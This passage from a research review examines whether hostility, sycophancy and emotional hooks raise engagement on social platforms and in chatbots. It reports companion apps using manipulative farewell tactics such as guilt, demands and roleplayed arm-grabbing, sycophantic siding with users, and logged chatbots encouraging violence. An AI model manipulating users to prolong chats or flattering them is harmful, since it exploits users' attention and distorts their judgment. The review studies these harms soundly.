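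All these studies compare posts that differ in many ways besides their wording. An angry post may spread because it concerns a dramatic event, or because its author has followers who like anger. Shares also don't measure time spent, since someone can share a headline in two seconds or read a long thread without liking or sharing it. Barrie, Atalay and ElKattan (2026) draw this distinction in their title, *Information Diets Are More Diverse in Attention Than in Engagement*. To learn whether hostility keeps people on a platform, researchers have to change how much of it users see.

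### What happens when researchers hide hostile posts

In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) recruited 742 users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube, who installed a browser extension that recorded their activity for two weeks. For the next six weeks, the extension hid toxic posts, comments and replies from a randomly chosen group, without telling them. It hid any text that a language classifier estimated more than 30% of human raters would consider toxic. This removed 7% of the content and lowered the average toxicity of what the group saw by 73%.

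Raters counted a comment as toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and "somewhat likely to make you leave a discussion". If such comments also drove people off the platform, hiding them should have increased use.

Instead, use fell slightly. An index combining time spent, content viewed, reactions, posts, visits and clicks on advertisements dropped by 0.054 standard deviations (SD, a measure of how much people typically differ). This is a very small effect, since researchers often call 0.2 SD small. The clearest change was on Facebook, where people spent 1.3 fewer minutes a day (a 9.2% drop) and saw 27% fewer advertisements. On Twitter they saw 6% fewer. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues estimate that the platforms lost about $440 in advertising revenue across all participants over the six weeks.

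The people who had toxic posts hidden from their feeds also spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other websites, mainly social media such as Reddit, so hiding the posts may have moved some of their browsing elsewhere without reducing it. If only one company removes hostile posts, it could lose visitors to rivals that keep them. Hiding toxic posts also made people's own posts and comments less toxic, by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter, so some of the hostility on a platform is a response to other hostility.

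In an earlier experiment on Facebook, showing people less content from like-minded sources did not change the time they spent there. The researchers cite this in response to the objection that removing any 7% of the posts might reduce use, because platforms tune their feeds for engagement. In a separate experiment, they showed 4,120 people selected posts instead of their own feeds. Those who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments, an increase of 18%, although they earned nothing for doing so. Curiosity is a plausible reason. The result supports the idea that toxicity itself draws clicks, at least when people first encounter it.

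For a more recent experiment on political hostility, reported in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,256 American users of X during the 2024 presidential campaign. A language model flagged political posts that had at least four of eight features, including contempt for the other party and support for undemocratic practices. Participants' feeds were left unchanged for three days. For the next week, a browser extension moved flagged posts down the feed for some participants and added extra ones for others. Each of these two groups had its own control group.

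People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the opposing party on a scale from 0 to 100, and those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers compare each shift to about three years of change in American attitudes. While scrolling, participants reported about 5 points less anger on a 100-point scale when hostile posts were moved down, and 5 points more when extra ones appeared. The difference in anger was no longer detectable in the survey after the experiment.

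Effects on use are less certain. In the 2024 version of the paper, neither change significantly affected time on X, number of visits, or the rates at which people liked and shared posts. Hostile political posts also didn't receive more engagement than moderate ones, which seems to conflict with the sharing studies. *Science* published the final version in November 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. According to ScienceBlog, people with less hostile feeds in that version spent somewhat less time on X and saw and liked fewer posts, but engaged at slightly higher rates with the posts they did see. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* also describes the reduction as slight. Whether a company sees engagement rise or fall in such a case depends on whether it tracks rates or totals.

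### What happens when researchers switch the algorithm

Some experiments have replaced the whole ranking system instead of moving selected posts. Kalra (2025) studied 8 million users of a TikTok-like platform in India, some of whom received randomly chosen posts instead of personalized ones. Those given random posts saw 27% less hateful content about minority groups, and their overall use fell by 35%. The drop in hateful content can't account for the whole fall in use, because a random feed also takes away the music, jokes and hobbies that a person likes. Users with the random feed shared a larger proportion of the toxic posts, which suggests that some people's taste for this material does not depend on an algorithm serving it.

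Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to either its algorithmic or its chronological feed for seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Among people who had previously chosen the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm raised a survey-based index of engagement by 0.14 SD. About 82% of those switched used X at least as much as before, compared with 77% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Among people who already used the algorithm, switching it off lowered engagement by 0.06 SD, which was not statistically significant.

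Political hostility is only one possible explanation for the extra use. The algorithm increased the proportion of posts from political activists by about 27%, but it also increased the share from entertainment accounts by about 22% and cut the share from news organizations by more than half. Some users might have stayed longer for the entertainment. The experiment tested the whole feed, so it can't attribute the extra use to any one change.

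Switching the algorithm on moved people's views on policy and current events about 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, but did not measurably change how they felt about the two parties. Switching it off changed neither. The researchers suggest that the algorithm leads people to follow new accounts, particularly those of conservative activists, and that people keep following these accounts afterwards. They acknowledge that people who choose a chronological feed may differ from other users in ways that affect the results.

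This asymmetry could help explain an earlier result. When Guess and colleagues (2023) moved Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds during the 2020 US election, engagement fell but there was no detectable effect on political attitudes. Those users had already spent years with the algorithm. Piccardi and colleagues did change how people felt about the other party by targeting hostile posts, so the type of post may matter more than whether an algorithm ranks the feed.

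The experiments moderately support the claim that hostile content makes people use platforms more. Hiding toxic posts slightly reduced several measures of activity, and the experiments that found larger effects also changed much besides hostility. None of the experiments tested what a platform would gain by adding more hostility year after year.

### The gap between what people click and what they say they want

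Extra use becomes a trap only if people would not endorse it on reflection. To investigate this, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated each tweet, in random order and without knowing which feed it came from.

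Tweets chosen by the algorithm expressed more anger, by 0.47 SD overall and 0.75 SD among political tweets. They also expressed more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 SD, and left readers feeling worse about those opponents and slightly better about their own side. Readers felt angrier, sadder and more anxious after reading the algorithm's tweets, but also a little happier, by 0.12 SD.

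For each tweet, participants said whether they wanted to see others like it. Overall, they slightly preferred the algorithm's choices, by 0.06 SD, but for political tweets they preferred the chronological ones, by 0.18 SD. Twitter's own tests had found that people spend more time on the platform with the algorithm. That extra time therefore isn't evidence that users want the political posts the algorithm shows them, though these results don't show that users regret their whole session.

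Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues describe a user who dislikes toxic posts but, when they see one, can't resist reading the comments and perhaps replying. More toxicity would make this person use the platform more and leave them worse off.

In the survey experiment, the researchers tested this by asking participants how much they would need to be paid to read similar posts again. There was suggestive evidence that participants wanted more money after a hateful post than after a neutral one. Swearing without hatred made no significant difference. Participants found the hateful post less entertaining than its milder counterpart, but the profane post more entertaining than its counterpart. A toxicity score that combines hatred and profanity would therefore group something people enjoy with something they would rather avoid.

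Companies can notice such a gap and keep the more engaging ranking anyway. Rathje and colleagues cite a New York Times report on internal Facebook research, which found that posts users rated "bad for the world" received more engagement than other posts. When Facebook tested a feature that moved those posts down the feed, engagement fell, and the company chose not to approve the feature. This is a clearer example of an engagement trap than a correlation between angry words and shares, because it links users' disapproval to both higher engagement and a product decision. However, it relies on a single news report about one feature.

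Ranking posts by what people say they want can also have drawbacks. Milli and colleagues reordered each participant's roughly twenty tweets so that the ones they said they valued came first. The new feed contained less anger and political hostility than the one Twitter's algorithm produced. But nearly all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, and attacks on the other side remained about as common as before.

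### Whom the outrage is aimed at

That result points to a pattern in most of this research, where the anger people reward is usually aimed at someone else. Rathje and colleagues found that posts by both liberal and conservative accounts spread further when they named the other side. The researchers couldn't tell from the data who shared the posts, but a reader who passes on an attack on a party they oppose is joining the attack, not responding to an insult. The researchers argue that sharing is public and that attacking opponents can be a good way to show loyalty to one's own group.

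Brady and colleagues' 2017 data fit this explanation. They estimated each user's politics from the accounts they followed, then compared retweets from the poster's side with retweets from the other side. The boost from moral-emotional language was larger within the poster's own side by 20% for gun control and 34% for climate change, but did not clearly differ for same-sex marriage. The hateful posts in Kalra's experiment were also about minority groups, and the hostile posts that Piccardi and colleagues used to increase exposure matched the participant's own politics.

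Readers may also see more anger in a message than its writer felt. For *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks inflates beliefs about intergroup hostility*, Brady, Luo and colleagues asked Twitter users how outraged they had felt while writing their messages, then asked observers to judge those messages. The observers consistently inferred more outrage than the writers reported. A quarrel can therefore attract an audience even when the original writer did not feel very strongly about it.

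Arguing with someone who disagrees is a different activity, and there is less evidence about it. In *Twitter (X) use predicts substantial changes in well-being, polarization, sense of belonging, and outrage*, people reported 0.19 standard deviations more outrage when they had been using Twitter. Encountering people with different opinions had no detectable relationship with outrage, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a large effect in either direction. Retweets and shares are weak measures of argument because they pass a message to other people instead of answering its author. Comments are a better measure, but many of the angry comments under a political post are presumably about the people it attacks rather than its author.

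The experiment on hiding toxic content is the main exception to this pattern. It removed rude comments and replies as well as posts, and its toxicity score measures how rude a text is, not whom it targets, so some of the hidden material could have been aimed at the participants themselves. It is therefore unclear from the drop in use whether people were drawn to insults directed at them or to strangers insulting each other. Only the first would closely resemble an assistant that provokes its user. When Milli and colleagues selected posts by people's stated preferences, attacks on those people's own side disappeared.

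## Do the same forces work in a private conversation with a chatbot?

Some of the forces that spread outrage on social media need a crowd, so they should weaken or vanish in a chat, which usually involves one person and one machine. Others need only someone to reply, so they could still operate there.

### What remains without an audience

On social media, an audience rewards outrage with likes and shares. The clearest difference in a private conversation with a chatbot is that there is no audience, so a user who wins an argument with it gains no standing with anyone.

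A chatbot can supply a substitute form of status by flattering users about their importance. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined the conversations of 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. The chatbots attached grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages, and in 3.6% they claimed that other people admired the user or soon would.

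It is harder to tell whether rivalry between groups matters in a private conversation. A chatbot belongs to no party, and insulting it doesn't defend anyone. Political topics alone may not hold people's attention either. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to discuss either policy debates or personal and emotional matters with a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Participants found the political conversations slightly less engaging than the personal ones at first, and about equally engaging over the whole month. But these chatbots did not side with users against political opponents the way the most shared posts do.

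A chatbot's reply also goes to only one person, so no feed can promote an angry reply to a wider audience. The closest equivalent to a feed's ranking is Chai's method of choosing one of several drafts to send. Preference training can also spread a habit from users who reward it to conversations with others, though more slowly than a feed spreads a post.

The urge to correct someone should also arise in a private chat, since it needs only two parties. The rude but wrong reply about the coffee cart gives the user a reason to answer, because she knows that each cup brings in $2.50. Being ordered about can also prompt a reply through reactance, the urge to resist or answer back when one feels pressed or controlled. However, people have less reason to persist in private than in a public thread, because the false claim reaches only someone who already knows better and there are no other readers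 it might mislead.

Curiosity works just as well in private, because it depends on a gap between what people know and what they want to know, and a chatbot can open one in a single sentence. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) describes three types, none of which requires an audience: escapist roleplay, pseudosocial companionship, and "epistemic rabbit holes."

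### Anger at someone else

Outrage on platforms mostly targets a third party, so its closest match in a private chat is an assistant that joins the user's anger at someone else. Suppose the owner of the coffee cart complains that her landlord charges $110 a day for her spot. The assistant could reply, "He's fleecing you, and people like him always get away with it." That gives her an ally and more to say about the landlord, but it doesn't help her fix a plan that loses $10 a day.

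This reply is sycophantic because the chatbot validates her grievance without knowing whether the rent is unfair. It contains no disagreement or antagonism towards her. If neighbouring pitches cost half as much, telling her so would just be agreeing with a justified complaint.

Assistants often take the user's side in personal disputes. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, gave 11 language models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post, but the models cleared the writer in 51% of cases on average. Reddit voters are not an authority on ethics, but a model that sides with the user against them this often is probably too lenient.

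The researchers then ran two randomized experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, participants read about a dispute and imagined being the person at fault. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. One version of the chatbot had instructions to treat the user's actions as justified, and the other to treat them as unjustified.

After the live conversations, people who had talked to the supportive version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than people who had talked to a version that condemned them. They were also half a point less willing to apologize or make amends, and said they were more likely to use the chatbot again for similar questions. These differences are causal, but they combine the effect of support with the effect of criticism.

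The supportive chatbot was also less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. This suggests that it made users surer of themselves mainly by leaving out the other side, which is milder than joining an attack. Cheng and colleagues did not measure anger, and users could not chat for longer because the number of rounds was fixed. The experiments show that taking sides can harden a quarrel, but the claim that shared anger keeps people chatting is an inference from the research on platforms.

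Researchers also differ in how they classify replies that take the user's side. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists endorsing a user's actions in a personal conflict as a form of sycophancy. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), an audit of AI companions, counts agreement with a complaint about a partner as emotional validation, giving the example "Sounds like his priorities are elsewhere". A developer who used the second classification and trained only against agreement with users' beliefs could fail to reduce such replies.

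In extreme cases, shared anger can be dangerous. Moore and colleagues found 82 messages in which users expressed violent thoughts about other people. The chatbot encouraged or facilitated violence in 17% of cases according to the paper's text and 33% according to its figure. One user believed an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend and wrote that he would kill the people responsible. The chatbot suggested he first try to bring her back, and endorsed retribution if he still wanted it afterwards. These logs come from people who had reported harm, so they don't show how often this happens to ordinary users.

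A company that measured only hostility towards the user would miss all of this, because the hostility is directed at others. This hostility is the closest thing a private chat has to platform outrage, and training against sycophancy could reduce it if the training covers users' grievances as well as their factual claims.

### What happens when a chatbot resists a goodbye

The strongest evidence that irritating users can prolong a conversation comes from companion apps, which offer friendship, romance or emotional support. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines how these apps respond when someone tries to leave.

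The researchers first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. Farewells appeared in 23% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12% of conversations in two other datasets. They were more common in longer conversations, in some cases appearing in over half. A company can therefore often tell when a user is about to leave.

In an audit of six apps, GPT-4o played the user. It exchanged four pairs of messages with a chatbot and then said it was leaving, 200 times per app. Two people classified the replies. In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of replies used some form of emotional manipulation. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, a wellness service called Flourish, produced no such replies.

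About a third of the manipulative replies suggested the user was leaving too soon. Others appealed to the chatbot's supposed feelings, demanded an answer, hinted at something worth staying for, or described physically holding the user back. A few ignored the goodbye.

The audit does not show why the chatbots wrote these replies. Chai had published a method for rewarding continued conversation, yet it had the lowest rate of clingy goodbyes of the five, so the link between such a reward and these replies can't be simple. A company's instructions, a character's personality or the text a model learned from could all produce the same replies.

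The main experiment tested whether the tactics work. The researchers had 1,161 people chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion built on GPT-4, and then pick a farewell from a short list. Jessie replied with a friendly goodbye or one of five tactics from the audit, chosen at random. Participants could then leave or continue for up to ten minutes. They later received a bonus for any extra time, but did not know about it when they decided.

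In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange on an imaginary app and rated their intention to stop using it. The table combines the results. The first three measures are averages of what people did after Jessie's answer, and the last is a rating from 0 to 100.

| Answer to the goodbye | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Words written | Intention to stop using the app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
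| Ordinary goodbye | 16 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 46 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 | 10.5 | 48 |
| Plea that the chatbot needs the user | 42 | 0.9 | 9.9 | 70 |
| Demand for an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 13.8 | 60 |
| Hint that it has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 | 17.4 | 43 |
| Grabbing the user's arm, in roleplay | 63 | 1.6 | 16.1 | 74 |

All five tactics made people stay longer and write more messages and words, and because people were randomly assigned, these effects are causal. The paper's headline result is that engagement rose by up to 14 times, but that multiple is large mainly because people who got an ordinary goodbye wrote almost nothing. The most effective tactic added 82 seconds and a little over three messages.

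To find out why people stayed, the researchers asked about anger, curiosity, guilt and enjoyment, then used mediation analysis to estimate how much of each tactic's effect each feeling explained. Anger helped explain why all five tactics led people to send more messages and write more words, but not why they stayed longer. De Freitas and colleagues interpret this as a sign of brief, intense replies, such as telling the chatbot off. Curiosity partly explained the hint's effect on all three measures. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained the effect of any tactic.

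The evidence about anger is weaker than that about the tactics. The researchers randomized what Jessie said, but not how people felt about it. Participants also rated their feelings after the conversation, so an irritating exchange could have caused some of the anger that seemed to explain it. The later experiments did not retest the anger result.

In a sample of 250 people who wrote back after a manipulative reply, about 75% repeated that they were leaving. A company that counted messages would have recorded all these attempts to leave as engagement. Around 43% of the sample were polite, 31% were curious and 15% reacted negatively, with some overlap. Negative reactions were most common after the arm-grabbing, at 33%, and included "Are you threatening me?" Yet 44% of that group were polite, and one person offered to talk again after eight that evening.

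The researchers tested only the hint in a further experiment with 1,160 people. It worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15. People who received the hint were 15 to 18 points more curious, on a 100-point scale, than those who received an ordinary goodbye, but they expected no more enjoyment from continuing.

People who read the imaginary exchange rated all five tactics as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. They were much more inclined to abandon the app after the arm-grabbing or the plea, and somewhat more inclined after the demand for an answer. The hint and the "leaving already" remark had no detectable effect on whether they intended to leave the app. Some participants in the earlier experiment also complained on Reddit that Jessie was clingy or possessive, so annoyance from a private conversation can still become public.

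These ratings concern one exchange on an app that nobody had used, so they may not predict whether users would really leave. Still, they suggest that the tactics differ commercially. Forceful ones bring a few more messages but risk losing the user, while the hint brought the most extra use with no visible downside.

The experiments come close to demonstrating an engagement trap. The tactics raised short-term use, and people mostly spent the extra time trying to leave or satisfying a curiosity they did not expect to enjoy. But the researchers did not ask participants whether they regretted the extra minutes or track whether they came back. The apps earn money from advertising, subscriptions or purchases, which gives most of the companies behind them a reason to keep people chatting. It is unknown whether any company trained or selected its chatbot for these replies.

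### Beyond goodbyes and companion apps

A goodbye is an unusually favorable moment to test provocation because the user would otherwise write almost nothing, so even an annoyed "I said I'm leaving" counts as a gain. In the middle of a conversation, a courteous answer may also draw a reply, so a provoking one would have to draw more writing from the user to count as a gain. None of the five tactics involved mocking users or telling them that a claim or plan was wrong. The demand for an answer and the arm-grabbing were controlling, which makes them relevant to antagonism, but they are a poor model of an assistant that disputes someone's business plan.

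De Freitas and colleagues excluded general assistants such as ChatGPT because companion apps promise an emotional relationship. But people also use general assistants for similar purposes. In a four-week experiment by Kirk and colleagues, a third of the participants had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the previous year, and most of that third had used general-purpose assistants.

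General assistants can use hooks too. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) provides a test for patterns such as cliffhangers, unfinished topics and guilt about the user's absence. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), a benchmark called DarkBench found manipulative design patterns in roughly half of conversations across 14 models. That figure covers several kinds of manipulation, so it doesn't show how common hooks are. *AI Watchdog* also notes that people who recognize manipulative design still say it influences them, which fits the polite replies to the arm-grabbing.

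In the coffee cart example, the assistant might write, "There's a second problem with your plan that most people miss. Want to hear it?" instead of describing the problem immediately. This hook exploits curiosity without hostility, and it would pass tests for both rudeness and flattery. The farewell experiments suggest it is a more plausible danger than an insult, because the comparable tactic raised use the most and put people off the least.

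In the chat logs of people harmed by chatbots, affection also seems to accompany long conversations. Moore and colleagues used a language model to label 391,562 messages with 28 codes, and checked a sample of 560 by hand. The model's labels matched those of the human majority for 78% of the sample. Where the researchers could identify the chatbot, it was mostly GPT-4o, a general-purpose model.

Conversations continued on average more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, whether from the user or the chatbot, as after other messages. They also tended to continue longer after messages in which the chatbot claimed or implied that it was sentient. The analysis accounted for how far into the conversation each message came.

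These results are correlations. A user who is already absorbed may both stay longer and prompt the chatbot to declare love. When users expressed romantic interest, for instance, the chatbot became 7.4 times as likely to do the same within three messages. The sample is also small and consists only of people who reported harm. The logs support a concern about affection, but none of the 28 codes covers hostility towards the user, so we can't tell from them whether antagonism was similarly linked to long conversations.

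Kirk and colleagues tested the causal effect of affection by adjusting an open model's internal activity to make it more or less friendly and eager for a relationship, then randomly assigning people to different versions. In the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the colder ones. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to four points, partly because people had come to like the colder versions more.

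The relationship-seeking versions increased attachment, making people six points sadder when conversations ended and raising their wish for future AI companionship by almost as much. Overall, 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. The researchers estimate that one additional person would show this pattern for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a colder one. Four weeks of these conversations brought no detectable benefit to emotional or social health.

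Most of these effects peaked at moderate warmth, and people liked the most effusive version less. The colder versions were formal, not rude, so the experiment did not test antagonism. The researchers also set the conversation schedule, so the experiment did not measure how much people would choose to talk. It does show that a chatbot can leave people wanting more of something they enjoy less, without starting an argument.

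### When the user starts the fight

A private argument can also begin with the user. In *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) worked with seven Reddit communities to invite people to discuss their behaviour with a chatbot. Moderators had removed comments by these people, and a classifier had rated the comments as toxic. Participants were not paid. The experiment had 893 participants and produced 553 conversations, with a median of three messages from each side.

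Some users swore at the chatbot, dismissed it or tried to trick it into breaking its instructions. It never responded angrily, and many of them gave up. The researchers suggest that people who misbehave to get a reaction have little reason to continue when they don't get one. This is evidence that hostile exchanges don't always sustain themselves. However, these users may have given up only because the chatbot stayed calm. A chatbot rewarded for each further message, which the experiment did not include, might learn to answer back.

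The first group of chatbots, used in 2023, asked people directly about the removed comment, including why they had written it. Many participants defended themselves or found the chatbot condescending. One asked, "The actual purpose of this bot is to piss me off, right?" People who felt judged often left quickly or became hostile.

For a second wave, the researchers made the chatbots more casual and had them begin with broader questions, such as what makes an online conversation productive. The share of conversations with hostility fell from 29% to 11%, and the share in which users reflected on their behaviour rose from 12% to 34%. This comparison cannot establish that the chatbot changes caused these differences, because the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two waves and also changed the invitation. Some later participants also used a newer model.

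Within each wave, the researchers did randomly assign people to talk to a chatbot or to a control group that agreed to take part but had no conversation, so this comparison can support causal conclusions. They found no significant change in how toxic people's comments were over the following month, or in how much people posted.

The two invitations provide some evidence on the other side. About 20% of people accepted the first, which mentioned their removed comment, while 9% accepted the second, which asked about their behaviour on Reddit in general. The confrontational first invitation may have drawn more people because they wanted to defend themselves. It may also have attracted the angriest ones, which would help explain why the first wave was more hostile. A company that counted only how many people started a conversation would prefer the confrontational invitation, even though the conversations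 that followed it went worse.

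## Do people keep using chatbots that disagree with them?

In experiments, people usually prefer chatbots that agree with them, but they sometimes write more to chatbots that disagree. Researchers have hardly tested which kind people go back to when nobody is paying them. It helps to keep three outcomes apart, because they can move in different directions:

- **Effort** is what a person puts into a session, such as the number of messages or words they write.
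- **Liking** covers enjoyment, trust, satisfaction and a stated wish to use the chatbot again.
- **Return** is whether the person really comes back of their own accord.

A stated wish to use the chatbot again counts here as liking it, not as continued use, because participants who say they would return may not do so. Most of the disagreeing chatbots in these experiments were told to question or correct users, not to insult them, so the results are about disagreement rather than antagonism.

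### Which chatbots people prefer

In March 2026, *Science* published the research by Cheng and colleagues on personal disputes. That version has three experiments with over 2,000 people, according to PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence flatters users into bad behavior*. Participants trusted and preferred the sycophantic chatbots, even though the chatbots distorted their judgment. According to the paper's abstract, the harmful feature "also drives engagement". The live conversations don't establish this because their length was fixed, so they measured only how much participants liked the chatbots.

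They also compared support only with criticism. Learning whether people enjoy the one or dislike the other requires a neutral chatbot as well.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* includes such a test. The researchers had 500 American adults describe a personal situation and discuss it briefly with three chatbots, three turns each. The chatbots appeared in random order as Models A, B and C. All three ran on GPT-4o and had the same instructions about tone, but they treated the user's views differently:

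- The sycophantic chatbot had instructions to agree with the user and support their reasoning.
- The neutral one offered several perspectives without taking a side. A second pass through the model removed any validation left in its drafts.
- The challenging one received a hidden opening exchange in which a user asked it to point out flaws and contradictions.

Participants then picked the chatbot they would most want to continue talking to, and 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. The published test statistic implies that the other two received 25.0% and 20.4%, but can't be used to tell which got which, so at least a fifth of participants preferred the chatbot that challenged them. Neither the topic nor the order of the chatbots made a detectable difference.

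People who chose the sycophantic chatbot were especially likely to say that it understood them best. Compared with people who chose the challenging one, they more often said their choice was the easiest to talk to and less often said it gave the most objective advice. The three groups did not differ detectably in how often they said their choice gave the most useful advice. In a separate experiment with 391 people, the sycophantic chatbot scored 0.54 SD higher than the neutral one on emotional support and 0.73 SD higher on esteem support (validation and recognition of the user's strengths). The two did not differ detectably on informational support.

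The 227 people who didn't choose the sycophantic chatbot split almost evenly between the other two. The gap of 23 people could easily be due to chance, so adding challenge to a neutral chatbot may have reduced first choices only slightly. Removing the affirmation seems to have reduced them more. But first choices don't show which chatbot people liked least, and some who chose the sycophantic one may have strongly disliked being challenged.

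Rathje, who led the research on posts about political opponents, also worked with other colleagues on three experiments in which people discussed political issues with sycophantic or disagreeable chatbots. The second experiment had 1,019 participants and the third had 1,183, according to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*. In the third, each kind of chatbot had one version that supplied facts and another that only validated or disagreed. People's enjoyment depended on the validation, and they regarded the disagreeable chatbots as biased.

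In contrast to that last finding, users of the challenging chatbot praised its objective advice. But those users were a minority who had chosen it themselves, and they were discussing their own lives. Someone may accept criticism of a plan to quit a job more readily than criticism of a political belief.

### How ordinary chatbots compare

Chatbots already tend to agree with users by default. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reports that, in research by Cheng and colleagues, a chatbot was on average 49% more likely than a human to affirm a person's existing view. Two other experiments compared chatbots given special instructions with one that had none, which shows what a company might gain or lose by changing its default.

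In a study published in *Computers in Human Behavior* in October 2026, Hall and Hart had 438 participants each choose a romantic or relationship problem that mattered to them and discuss it with one of three chatbots. One chatbot validated their thinking, one raised objections, and one was a popular model with its ordinary settings. Lee (2026) summarizes the study in Korean in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*.

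People who talked to the validating chatbot liked it more, enjoyed the conversation more and were more eager to use it again. The ordinary chatbot had much the same effects as the validating one. Lee gives the direction of these results but not their size, so it is unclear how much less users would like a company's chatbot if it became more challenging.

For *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) created four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: a baseline with no special instructions, a mildly sycophantic version, a strongly sycophantic version and an "objective" version. The objective version was told to judge claims on their merits, disagree when appropriate and hold its position unless the user offered new evidence or a valid reason. It was also told to remain respectful and avoid needless disagreement.

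In one experiment, 200 people each discussed three policy questions (stronger content moderation, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics) with one of the chatbot versions, then rated it on five-point scales. The objective version averaged 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic one. It scored 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the baseline. The two sycophantic versions did not score significantly higher than the baseline on any of these measures.

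A company would therefore gain little approval by making an ordinary chatbot more flattering, but could lose a fair amount of it by making the chatbot more independent. Similarly, Kirk and colleagues found that people liked the most effusive chatbot in their study less than a moderately warm one.

The low score for respect is odd because the instructions called for respect. Naveed and Fain did not vary agreement and tone separately, so the objective version may have been curt as well as less agreeable. Or people may find even courteous disagreement disrespectful. A company that relies on users' ratings of respect to detect antagonism could therefore mistake honest disagreement for hostility and train its chatbot to flatter again. Having independent raters judge only the tone of replies would help catch this mistake.

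### How much people write

People liked Hall and Hart's challenging chatbot less than the validating one, but they wrote it longer replies and explained their thinking in more depth. They also felt they had learned more. The ordinary chatbot's results were again similar to the validating one's.

In the policy discussions, by contrast, the number of exchanges (one user message and one reply) barely changed. The table gives Naveed and Fain's results for effort and each version's accuracy in a separate test where a user kept objecting to its answers and supporting a wrong one.

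| Version | Correct after repeated objections | Exchanges per policy discussion | Words added to an email after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | 3.57 | 14.7 |
| Baseline | 59.6% | 3.38 | 8.9 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | 3.41 | 6.7 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | 3.28 | 8.8 |

Participants had about 6% more exchanges with the objective version than with the baseline, but the differences among the four versions were not statistically significant. With only about 50 people per version, the experiment could have missed an effect of that size, and a company with millions of users might care about 6%. The design also limited how far the versions could differ. Participants had to complete a minimum number of exchanges, could not go beyond seven, and were paid for their time, so they may have stopped as soon as they had done enough, whichever chatbot they got.

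The two experiments don't necessarily conflict. Hall and Hart's result concerns the length of replies, while Naveed and Fain counted exchanges, and a person can write longer messages without writing more of them. The topics also differed, and people may have more to say about a troubling relationship than about single-use plastics.

Another measure of effort is how much people add to their writing when they revise it. Naveed and Fain had 198 other people draft two emails, one to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones and one to a property manager about noisy neighbours. Each person then revised the drafts after getting feedback from one version of the chatbot. Those who used the objective version added the most words, although only the difference from the mildly sycophantic version was clearly larger than chance. The number of exchanges was again almost the same across versions, at about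 three per email.

The extra revision did not produce detectably better emails. A language model graded the drafts without being told which chatbot had given the feedback. Average gains were 0.24 to 0.34 points on a five-point scale, with no significant difference in final quality. The emails were short and fairly easy, so better feedback may have had little room to help.

Validation could shorten replies by leaving people with less to say. In one of the experiments in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 592 people discussed a personal situation with either the sycophantic or the neutral chatbot. Those who got the sycophantic one felt 0.26 standard deviations more strongly that they had already talked it through enough. The question was about a later conversation with a friend, partner or relative, but someone who feels finished with a subject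 may also write less to a chatbot.

Agreement can also add work for users if it leaves a mistake in place. Naveed and Fain report that in *Invisible Saboteurs*, a small experiment by Bo and colleagues, sycophantic help made it harder for novices to correct their misconceptions in a technical task. A person still working from a false assumption may need more attempts, much as Bing's users searched more when a bug gave them bad results. More activity would then be a sign that the chatbot was too agreeable.

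These results suggest that the type of chatbot a company favoured in training would depend on what it measured. Ratings or users' stated intentions to return would favour the agreeable chatbots. The number of words users typed might favour the challenging one, if Hall and Hart's result holds more widely. The number of exchanges would give little reason to choose either, at least based on the policy discussions. A chatbot can challenge users without being rude, so rewarding it for getting long replies from them could encourage needless contradiction before it encouraged insults.

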